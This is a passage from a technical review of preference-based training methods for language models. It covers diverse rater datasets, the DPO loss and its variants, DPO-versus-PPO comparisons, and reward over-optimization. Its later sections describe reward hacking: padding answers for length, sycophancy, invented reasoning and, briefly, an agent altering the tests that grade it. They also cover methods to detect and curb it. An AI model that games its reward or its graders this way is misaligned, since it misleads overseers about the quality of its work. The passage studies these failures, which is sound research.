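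People from different backgrounds tended to raise different topics, and the ranking of the models changed with the group doing the rating. The researchers also simulated choosing one model for everybody from a small sample's ratings, and found that sampling from a narrow group could leave people outside it less satisfied. The models are now long out of date, but the finding that the choice of raters affects the result doesn't depend on them. How much of the variation came from values is harder to say, because participants wrote their own prompts and a group's scores may partly reflect its topics. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn about the same confounding. The conversations were also almost all in English.

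Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues described in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), deals with a different obstacle, which is that raters may have only similar answers to choose from. The team first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that their choices among answers varied much more than the answers that 21 leading models gave. If a developer samples four answers from one of these models, all four may express much the same values. A rater who holds other values can then choose only on length or style, and recruiting more such raters won't reveal what they want.

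The researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of answers that expressed different values. Training methods learned people's varied preferences much better from these sets than from ordinary samples. Meta used the technique to collect almost 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of about 2,500 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's judgments on the same prompt.

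The result means that a diverse group of raters is worth paying for only if the answers they compare differ in ways they care about. Both datasets also show that recording who made each choice is practical on a large scale. But five countries leave out most of the world, and a developer who learns what people prefer from a representative sample still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

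### The claimed trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that choosing better raters would not be enough to solve the problem. According to their "alignment trilemma", no form of RLHF can represent diverse human values, remain feasible to compute and resist manipulation all at once. They say that true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million samples, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 they attribute to current systems.

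Their own definition doesn't support the first of these numbers. They call a policy representative if the developer's estimate of its average value to the population is within a small error, ε, of the true average. For one fixed policy, people drawn at random and values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

With ε at 0.01, about 18,400 people are enough for 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on population size, so the same sample would work for Iceland or the whole world. Estimating a million fixed policies at once to that accuracy would take only about 87,500 people.

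The calculation applies to a policy fixed in advance, but a developer uses the data to choose a trained model. It therefore doesn't show that 18,400 people are enough to train a good model, only that a fresh sample of that size could be used to test the finished one against the paper's definition. Passing that test would mean little, because under that definition a model that everybody dislikes is "representative" if the developer correctly estimates how much they dislike it.

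Other parts of the argument are weak too. Sahoo and colleagues state a lower bound on the computation required but don't derive it, and they refer to "complexity sketches" in their list of limitations. The formula has n in the denominator. If n is the size of the population, as it is elsewhere in the paper, larger populations would be easier to serve. They also say that robustness collapses if about 5% of the labels are corrupt, but corrupting 5% of values between 0 and 1 can move their average by at most 0.05, although optimization could magnify the error. Their figure for current systems is far below the more than one million comparisons used for Llama 2. They also describe raters as predominantly Western, which doesn't match OpenAI's survey.

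A weaker version of the argument still holds. A developer who wants an error of 0.01 for each group, not just for the average, needs about 18,400 people per group, or roughly 10 million for 540 groups. The number of people needed therefore depends on how finely the developer divides the population, which is partly an ethical decision. Sahoo and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers document which values and threats they have left out, and explain why. They are also right that selecting raters for agreement suppresses minority views, as a filter like HelpSteer3's can.

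The calculation also assumes that people report how much they value a policy on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide.

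## Training with or without a separate reward model

Direct alignment trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or the trial-and-error stage of RLHF. The hidden voting rule remains, because the usual methods still rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. In its simplest form, direct alignment also limits training to the answers already in the dataset, and much of the debate over it concerns how much this limit worsens the results.

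### Deriving the loss

The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for RLHF's ideal policy, written here as an exact equation:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of just 100 tokens.

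Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term measures how much more likely the ideal policy is to write the answer than the reference model is. The second term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Replacing the ideal policy with the policy in training, π, gives a loss that a computer can calculate:

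margin = β × (log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. This is the loss that developers use to fit a reward model, except that changes in the policy's log-probabilities replace the scores. Developers can minimize it much as in supervised fine-tuning, without sampling answers.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, compared with the reference model, the policy's log-probability is 2 higher for the preferred answer and 3 lower for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. The next update raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with a weight of σ(−0.5), or 0.38. The weight was 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin was 0, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could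 cause the model to degenerate.

For the chest-pain question, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy. DPO's average loss is lowest when the margin equals the score gap that a reward model would have learned, so with β at 0.1 the ideal policy again reassures the user 98% of the time.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 6, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss 0.47.

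The resulting models can be very different. Suppose the reference model writes the preferred and rejected answers 10% of the time each. If the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, the policy writes the preferred answer 74% of the time. If they fall by 1 and 6 instead, it writes the preferred answer only 3.7% of the time, and the combined share of all other answers rises from 80% to 96%. The training loss on this pair doesn't determine which of those other answers become more likely.

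Researchers call this likelihood displacement. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), it can shift probability from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe. The problem arises mainly when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. For example, suppose both answers refuse a dangerous request and raters prefer the more polite one. Lowering the probability of the blunt refusal can also lower that of the polite one, which leaves more probability for answers that comply.

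*Unintentional Unalignment* introduces a score that uses the model's internal representations of the two answers to find such pairs. Filtering out the pairs with the highest scores prevented the failure. Near-identical answers therefore harm DPO training, and developers should remove them beforehand.

A fall in both probabilities can also be useful. If both answers in a pair are mediocre, the policy should move toward better ones that the dataset doesn't contain. Song, Swamy and colleagues showed in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that DPO can do this when the model generalizes well from its training pairs. When it doesn't, DPO can raise the probability of poor answers instead. Developers can't tell from the loss which has happened, so they have to read what the model writes.

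### Variants of the loss

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare several methods that change part of DPO:

- **Identity preference optimization (IPO)** penalizes the squared distance between the margin and 1. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can push the margin up without limit if every label for a pair agrees, as it must when a dataset has one label per pair.
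- **Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use a thumbs up or down.
- **Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, which reduces the bias toward long answers.
- **Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** also drops the reference model, and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in one stage.

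### What a fixed dataset has to cover

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example of how DPO can go wrong on answers outside the dataset. The reference model writes answer 1 half the time and answer 2 the other half, and never writes answer 3. The dataset contains one comparison, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. Any policy that never writes answer 2 minimizes the DPO loss, including one that writes answer 3 nine times out of ten. RLHF can't produce that policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never writes.

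Real language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and real raters are less consistent. Song and colleagues proved a more general result about coverage, which is how well the answers in a dataset represent what a policy might write. In their analysis, the answers come from the reference model. Global coverage means that there is a constant C such that, for every policy, prompt and answer,

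π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

Local coverage requires this only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is a very strict condition. For any answer, there is a possible policy that always writes it, so C must be at least 1 divided by the reference model's probability of that answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each a 50% probability, C must be at least 10^30.

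Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the best policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. The difference comes from the KL penalty. RLHF estimates the penalty on answers sampled from the current policy, so it can penalize answers that stray far from the reference model. DPO never samples from the policy, so its training can end with an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though its derivation starts from the KL penalty.

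This is a worst-case result, and the constant for local coverage can also be large. Raheja and Pochhi describe the weaker condition as covering only the best policy, but the theorem assumes coverage of every policy near the reference model. Online training also generates new answers without collecting new human labels, so the reward model still learns from a fixed set of comparisons and can misjudge answers unlike those it has seen.

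Song and colleagues' method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the missing KL penalty without a reward model. It applies the DPO loss to the existing comparisons and estimates the penalty from new, unlabeled answers. HyPO beat DPO on summarization and general chat, so at least part of DPO's weakness comes from training without new answers rather than from lacking a reward model.

### Which model has the easier task

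A separate reward model can also help or hurt because of what each model is able to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first compared RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimization:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | Equal results | DPO does at least as well |
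| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

If the policy is too limited, RLHF can still learn the correct reward and then find the best policy available. DPO may produce a worse one, and training on newly generated answers doesn't necessarily help. If the reward model is too limited, it loses information that DPO could have used.

Shi and colleagues argue that when data is limited, the reward model usually has the easier task. It only scores finished answers, while the policy has to choose every token. For example, after the words "Chest tightness is", the policy needs to have learned which continuations lead to good answers, and this depends on both the reward and what the reference model tends to write.

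Shi and colleagues proved that learning a separate reward model can take fewer comparisons than DPO in a simplified task with two-token answers, where only k of d features affect the reward at the first token. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's can shrink no faster than d/n once n is large. They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features matter in a real reward model. With 4,096 features, k log d would be 35% to 62% of d, so a reward model would need about that fraction of the comparisons DPO needs for the same error if the constants in the two formulas were equal.

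Even that saving requires an estimator that limits how many features it uses, which is hard to compute when there are many features. The guarantee for a more practical estimator is no better than DPO's in the range where the limit on DPO applies. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO as the training data shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000. This supports the general argument, but GPT-2 Large is small and old.

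### The 2024 comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on summarization and short dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues then showed how much PPO depends on tuning. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and measured how many introductory problems it solved within five attempts:

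| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| DPO on new answers | 34.2% |
| PPO, small batches | 18.0% |
| PPO, with normalized training signals | 38.1% |
| PPO, also with large batches | 42.3% |
| PPO, also with a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

The first PPO result alone would have made DPO look much better. On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, tuned PPO solved 22.4% and supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2%. A model trained with DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved none and often wrote meaningless code. PPO's reward in both tests came from running the programs, so these results favor reinforcement learning with checkable rewards but are little evidence about learned reward models.

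The gap was smaller in dialogue. When both models were trained on Anthropic's public comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and the rest were ties. When Xu and colleagues instead ran DPO on the model's own answers, labeled by a reward model, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28%.

On a safety dataset, DPO's results depended heavily on how the starting model and the data were prepared. When the starting model had not trained on similar data, only 55.4% of its answers after DPO were safe. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Removing the pairs in which both were safe made the model less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% without either step and gave more helpful answers.

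Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and PPO on the same five datasets, using up to 60,908 comparisons from each, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

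PPO also averaged 2.3 points higher than DPO in safety, but only because of the dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on answers. On those comparisons, PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. Across the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind on average.

The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A larger reward model helped PPO mostly in mathematics. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised its score on one math test from 53 to 58, but raised its overall average by only 0.6 points. These results are a strong argument for improving the comparison data first.

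### Four methods and five qualities

An average can hide how methods differ. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mix of about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples. They measured factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (whether a refusal also offers constructive help). An AI judge, Llama 3.1 70B, compared most answers with a reference answer.

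To compare the models' safety, the table shows how often each one accepted harmful requests from two datasets it had not been trained on, and how often its refusals were at least as constructive as the reference answers.

| Method | Accepted, BeaverTails | Accepted, DataAdvisor | Constructive refusals, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58% | 91% | 10% |
| PPO | 18% | 2% | 46% |
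| DPO | 11% | 2% | 63% |
| KTO | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| ORPO | 42% | 46% | 23% |

People agreed with the judge on 98% of safety verdicts, so errors by the judge are unlikely to explain these gaps. But the ranking depends on the starting model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2, leaving out PPO, the model accepted 17% of the BeaverTails requests after KTO training and 42% after DPO training.

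Their other main conclusions are less secure. They report that DPO and KTO were the most factual on unfamiliar prompts, and that PPO best balanced conciseness and proactivity. However, the paper contains two conflicting sets of figures for PPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, its factuality is either 59% or 66% and its conciseness either 58% or 17%. If the second set is right, PPO was about as factual as KTO (66%) and less concise than DPO (32%). People also agreed with the judge on only 63% of conciseness verdicts.

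Testing with five measures, including diversity and factuality, is still useful because a single win rate would combine separate effects. For example, DPO's long answers helped it give constructive refusals but made it wordy on ordinary requests.

### Fresh answers for DPO

Developers can use DPO's simple loss without a fixed dataset. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates two new answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the developer updates the policy on these pairs.

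Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this can work so well. The first round moves the policy closer to the target, so its next answers cover the target better and their labels are more informative. Suppose C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target (in a somewhat different sense from Song and colleagues' C), and R limits how far apart the two can be. To get within an error of ε, the number of comparisons grows roughly as

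fixed data: C/ε²

on-policy data: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

With C at 1 million, R at 10 and ε at 0.1, the first formula gives 100 million and the second 4.6 million. Both figures leave out constants and other factors, so they aren't predictions for a real model. The proof also assumes a simplified policy and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods still need about C comparisons before they learn much, so fresh answers don't solve the problem of a starting model that almost never writes anything good.

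Kim and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a reward model labeling the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length, the starting model won 32.0% of the time. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised this to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds.

The on-policy model received new labels in every round, while the other model reused its old ones, so some of the gain may have come from having more labels. The experiment also used a separate reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid. A developer could use human raters or an AI judge instead, but each new batch would still need labels.

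When a developer repeats DPO, Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference model throughout. If the developer replaces it with the latest policy after each round, every round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again. Five rounds with β at 0.1 then have the same ideal result as one round with β at 0.02, which is a much weaker penalty than the developer chose.

### Memory, computing and tuning

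PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates the final score of an unfinished answer. It trains the policy and the value model together. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains just the policy.

In a common training setup, a model being trained takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter and a frozen one takes 2. If every model has 13 billion parameters, PPO needs roughly 470 gigabytes, DPO 230, and SimPO and ORPO 210, not counting memory for the text being processed. A smaller reward model, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, reduces PPO's total.

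PPO also has to generate new answers throughout training, which Ivison and colleagues describe as usually slow. DPO on fixed data skips this step. On-policy DPO needs new answers and labels for them, but it can generate the answers in large batches between updates and doesn't need a value model.

The effort of tuning is harder to estimate. Xu and colleagues found that a few PPO settings can determine whether training improves or harms the model. DPO has fewer settings, but its results depend on how well the data matches the model and on which preference pairs the developer removes. Simpler reinforcement learning algorithms have narrowed the difference in effort. Song and colleagues note that one of them, REINFORCE, also works well for language models, and it can run without a value model.

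### Choosing a method

Open training recipes often use both approaches. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 on the comparisons with DPO before moving on to checkable rewards, and its Olmo 3 models followed the same order in 2025. This order fits the evidence from 2024, since learning from comparisons with DPO takes little compute and reinforcement learning had its clearest advantage when a program could check the result, but these recipes don't show that another order would do worse.

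DPO on fixed data is a sensible first choice for a team that has little computing power and whose comparison data contains answers similar to those its own model gives. If the team can label new answers, on-policy DPO is probably worth the extra cost. Full RLHF is easier to justify when the team has a reliable reward model and enough experience to tune the training. If the reward model is poor, DPO may do better. A team that has only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can use KTO.

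The existing experiments don't settle how much of RLHF's advantage comes from the reward model and how much from fresh answers. To find out, researchers could give four copies of a current model the same budget of 50,000 human comparisons:

1. DPO on 50,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers.
2. RLHF with a reward model fitted to those comparisons.
3. On-policy DPO, with the same reward model labeling new answers.
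4. On-policy DPO, with people labeling 10,000 new comparisons in each of five rounds.

Comparing the first and fourth copies would show how much fresh answers help when the number of human labels stays the same. Comparing the second and third would show whether the reinforcement learning algorithm matters once both methods use the same reward model. Each method should get the same amount of tuning, and people who took no part in the labeling should judge the final answers. The test should include prompts that the starting model rarely answers well, because the theory predicts the largest differences there.

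## How far a learned reward can be optimized

In both RLHF and direct alignment, the policy learns from an imperfect estimate of what people want. Past some point, further training makes its answers worse even as the learned score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization. Reward hacking is the behavior behind it, such as padding an answer because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming for it. Most of the evidence suggests that a better reward model only delays the problem.

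### The rise and fall of true reward

To observe over-optimization, researchers have to measure real quality throughout training, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people. They had this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

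They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself doesn't change, but its chosen answers drift from its usual ones by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is not the penalty weight. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. It is 1.18 with 100 samples and 1.16 with 60,000, so stopping early loses little gold reward in this example. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

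The second way was reinforcement learning, for which the best fit was

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. The table shows how lowering β changes the peak if α is 1.

| Fitted β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 |

A better reward model makes the peak higher and moves it much further out, but there is still a peak as long as β is above zero.

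More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same ones four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

These formulas describe one set of experiments, and nobody has derived them from first principles. The gold model also leaves out a second source of error, which is that real raters sometimes choose answers that seem good but aren't.

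Direct alignment is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, quality can start to decline before training has gone through the comparisons once. GPT-4 has biases of its own, so these results are weaker evidence about true quality than human verdicts would be. They still make it unlikely that the separate reward model is the root cause of overoptimization.

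### Why answers get longer

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the training data. Random noise in the scores would not cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score, which measures quality, plus independent noise, and that quality and noise each follow a bell curve. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has half the variance of quality, two-thirds of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising.

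Length is the standard example. Raters often prefer the longer of two answers, because it usually contains more or looks thorough. A reward model trained only on answers of ordinary length can learn that longer is better without learning when this stops being true. Suppose it adds 0.3 points for an extra paragraph of padding, which corresponds to a 57% chance of winning a comparison. With the penalty weight at 0.1, the ideal policy writes the padded answer 20 times as often as the equally good short one.

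In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that summaries from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 142 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 341 after reinforcement learning. Their overlap with human-written reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. Wang and colleagues cite research that attributes a large part of RLHF's apparent gains to length. They also describe reward models for reasoning that score longer steps higher even when the logic is the same.

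In the 2024 study of direct alignment, correcting the objective for length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not eliminate over-optimization and may have worsened it.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues proposed a general explanation in April 2026, the proxy compression hypothesis. It names three forces:

- **Objective compression:** a reward reduces the many qualities of a good answer to one number or verdict. A valid proof and a fabricated one that looks valid can then earn the same reward.
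- **Optimization amplification:** training pushes the policy toward whichever high-scoring answers are cheapest to produce.
- **Evaluator–policy co-adaptation:** when developers update the policy and its evaluator together, both can settle into the same blind spots.

The resulting shortcuts include relying on surface features, such as length or agreement with the user, inventing reasoning, and exploiting the weaknesses of a particular judge. In the most extreme case, an agent alters the tests that grade it.

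The hypothesis predicts that the shortcuts a policy finds will be features that survive the compression and are easy to produce, whereas Goodhart's law doesn't predict which shortcuts it will find. Length fits this prediction well, but researchers knew about the length problem before they had the hypothesis, so this is not a strong test.

A second prediction is that less compressed rewards should be harder to exploit, but the evidence is mixed. A code test that returns only pass or fail compresses quality to a single bit. Yet Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, note that checkable rewards allow much longer training than preference reward models do. The accuracy of a reward's information seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

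The hypothesis also implies that reward hacking worsens as policies become more capable. However, Gao and colleagues' larger policy did not over-optimize more than the smaller one, although they tried only two sizes and neither model could tamper with its own tests. Wang and colleagues give no way to measure compression, so a developer can't use the hypothesis to estimate how long a particular reward model will remain reliable. The hypothesis is more useful for grouping remedies by the force they act on.

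### What a KL penalty can do

The KL penalty limits amplification by keeping the policy close to answers the reward model can score reliably. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. A policy trained with the penalty stopped drifting from its starting point sooner, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than that of a policy trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

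Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the damage from a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β, where β is the penalty weight. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5 points, the ideal policy raises that answer's probability relative to a correctly rated one by a factor of 1.6 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.1.

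A strong penalty also has drawbacks. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, a KL penalty shortened the average summary from 341 tokens to 261. In a separate test of sycophancy with the same Llama model, it made the model less likely to give in to mistaken users but lowered its helpfulness score from 79.2 to 70.1. The penalty discourages all movement away from the reference model, whether good or bad.

A KL penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds t is 1/t². A policy copies the reference model 999 times out of 1,000, and otherwise gives an answer that scores above 10,000. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.01. If it instead gives an answer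 that scores above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score still rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. The policy can reach any average score with almost no penalty, and its answers need not be any better than before. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the first of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't seem to have this problem. Scores from two public models looked light-tailed on realistic or random text, with one ambiguous case. A search for high-scoring nonsense found only sequences so improbable that using one in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The tests covered only two fairly small models, but a developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

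Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues also proved that light-tailed errors are harmless in the long run if they are independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Errors from a bias toward length aren't independent of quality, because they are largest on the answers that padding has made worse.

### Combining reward models

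If one reward model overrates an answer, another may not. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

Combining the scores of five reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when each had its own pretraining run. Some reward hacking remained because all five had learned from the same comparisons. Models trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long, and models trained for factual consistency wrote ones that were too short.

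Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that as the ensemble grows, errors that average out to zero disappear while shared errors remain. Averaging five models whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 reduces that standard deviation to about 0.45, but it doesn't reduce a bias of 0.5 toward length that all five share.

Ensembles also take computing power that could go into one larger model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones that had about the same total size. The ensemble led to worse policies in all four summarization tests but better ones in both tests of general instructions. An ensemble is a doubtful choice unless the developer has the computing power to pretrain several full-sized models separately.

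### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers corrects the reward model where the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and refits the reward model each time, the gold reward becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

where β is the fitted coefficient. The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that every round works as well as the first. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which the gains shrank from round to round.

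Baldo and colleagues tested a cheaper version. They trained a counseling model against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences and listed the tricks the counseling model had learned. They then added about 15,000 new training pairs, in which the rejected response used one of these tricks, to the original 30,000. The new reward model was almost exactly as accurate as the original on the standard test (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a counseling model against it, the score again rose while quality rose and then fell, mostly because of new tricks.

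This is the most direct evidence that repairs delay over-optimization. It also fits poorly with the idea that evaluators and policies settle into shared blind spots, because most of the old blind spots disappeared. But the original reward model helped choose the winning responses in the new pairs, so it could have passed on errors that fresh human judgments would have corrected.

Which answers people label also matters, as Dandapanthula and colleagues showed with their method of sampling rare answers. Suppose 100 flawed answers together make up 0.1% of a model's output, and each label corrects only one answer. The researchers' theorem for this simplified case implies that about 1,500 well-chosen labels are enough to find all the flawed answers with 95% confidence. With ordinary sampling, even 70,000 labels would almost certainly miss some.

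### Methods that act during training

Several methods from 2026 leave the reward model alone and change how the policy uses its scores. Ono and colleagues start from a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The worst mistake is to put an answer on the wrong side of the average. Their method, SignCert-PO, therefore estimates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer across:

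margin = distance of the score from the average / distance of the answer's features from the average

The method multiplies an answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/margin. The margin is the answer's score above average divided by its feature distance, and ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but the first has a feature distance of 1 and the second, which is much more unusual, has a distance of 10. Their margins are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the first keeps 80% of its effect. The second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score.

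In the hardest summarization test, a larger reward model scored the policy's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time with SignCert-PO and 21% with ordinary training. The benefit shrank to about one percentage point (91.2% against 89.9%) with the strongest model, whose reward model made fewer mistakes. When the KL penalty was very small, quality collapsed with either method. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the larger reward model's scores, which a real developer wouldn't have.

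Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, looks for reward hacking as it appears during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and describes any suspicious pattern that the reward model seems to favor. A smaller model checks later answers for these patterns, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the policy's reward.

Baldo and colleagues tried it on counseling and short stories, with a separate benchmark for each:

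| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The same language model wrote the penalties and scored the counseling benchmark, which could have favored Dynalize. But another judge, Kimi K3, also scored it higher, by 4.06 to 3.54 at the end of training. Scores still fell slightly from their peak, although some of the drop could be chance. The method can only penalize a trick once it has started to spread.

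Before the main training, Beigi and colleagues train one model to exploit the reward model and another, the auditor, to detect this exploitation from the reward model's internal activations. During the main training, the auditor reduces suspicious rewards. This shortened the average summary to 157 tokens, compared with 219 for an ensemble, and gave the best overlap with the reference summaries.

### Putting the learned reward last

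Developers can also limit how long they train on a reward that a policy can exploit. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes the full procedure Amazon used to train a public base model with 106 billion parameters. Amazon followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work. RLHF was the eighth and last stage.

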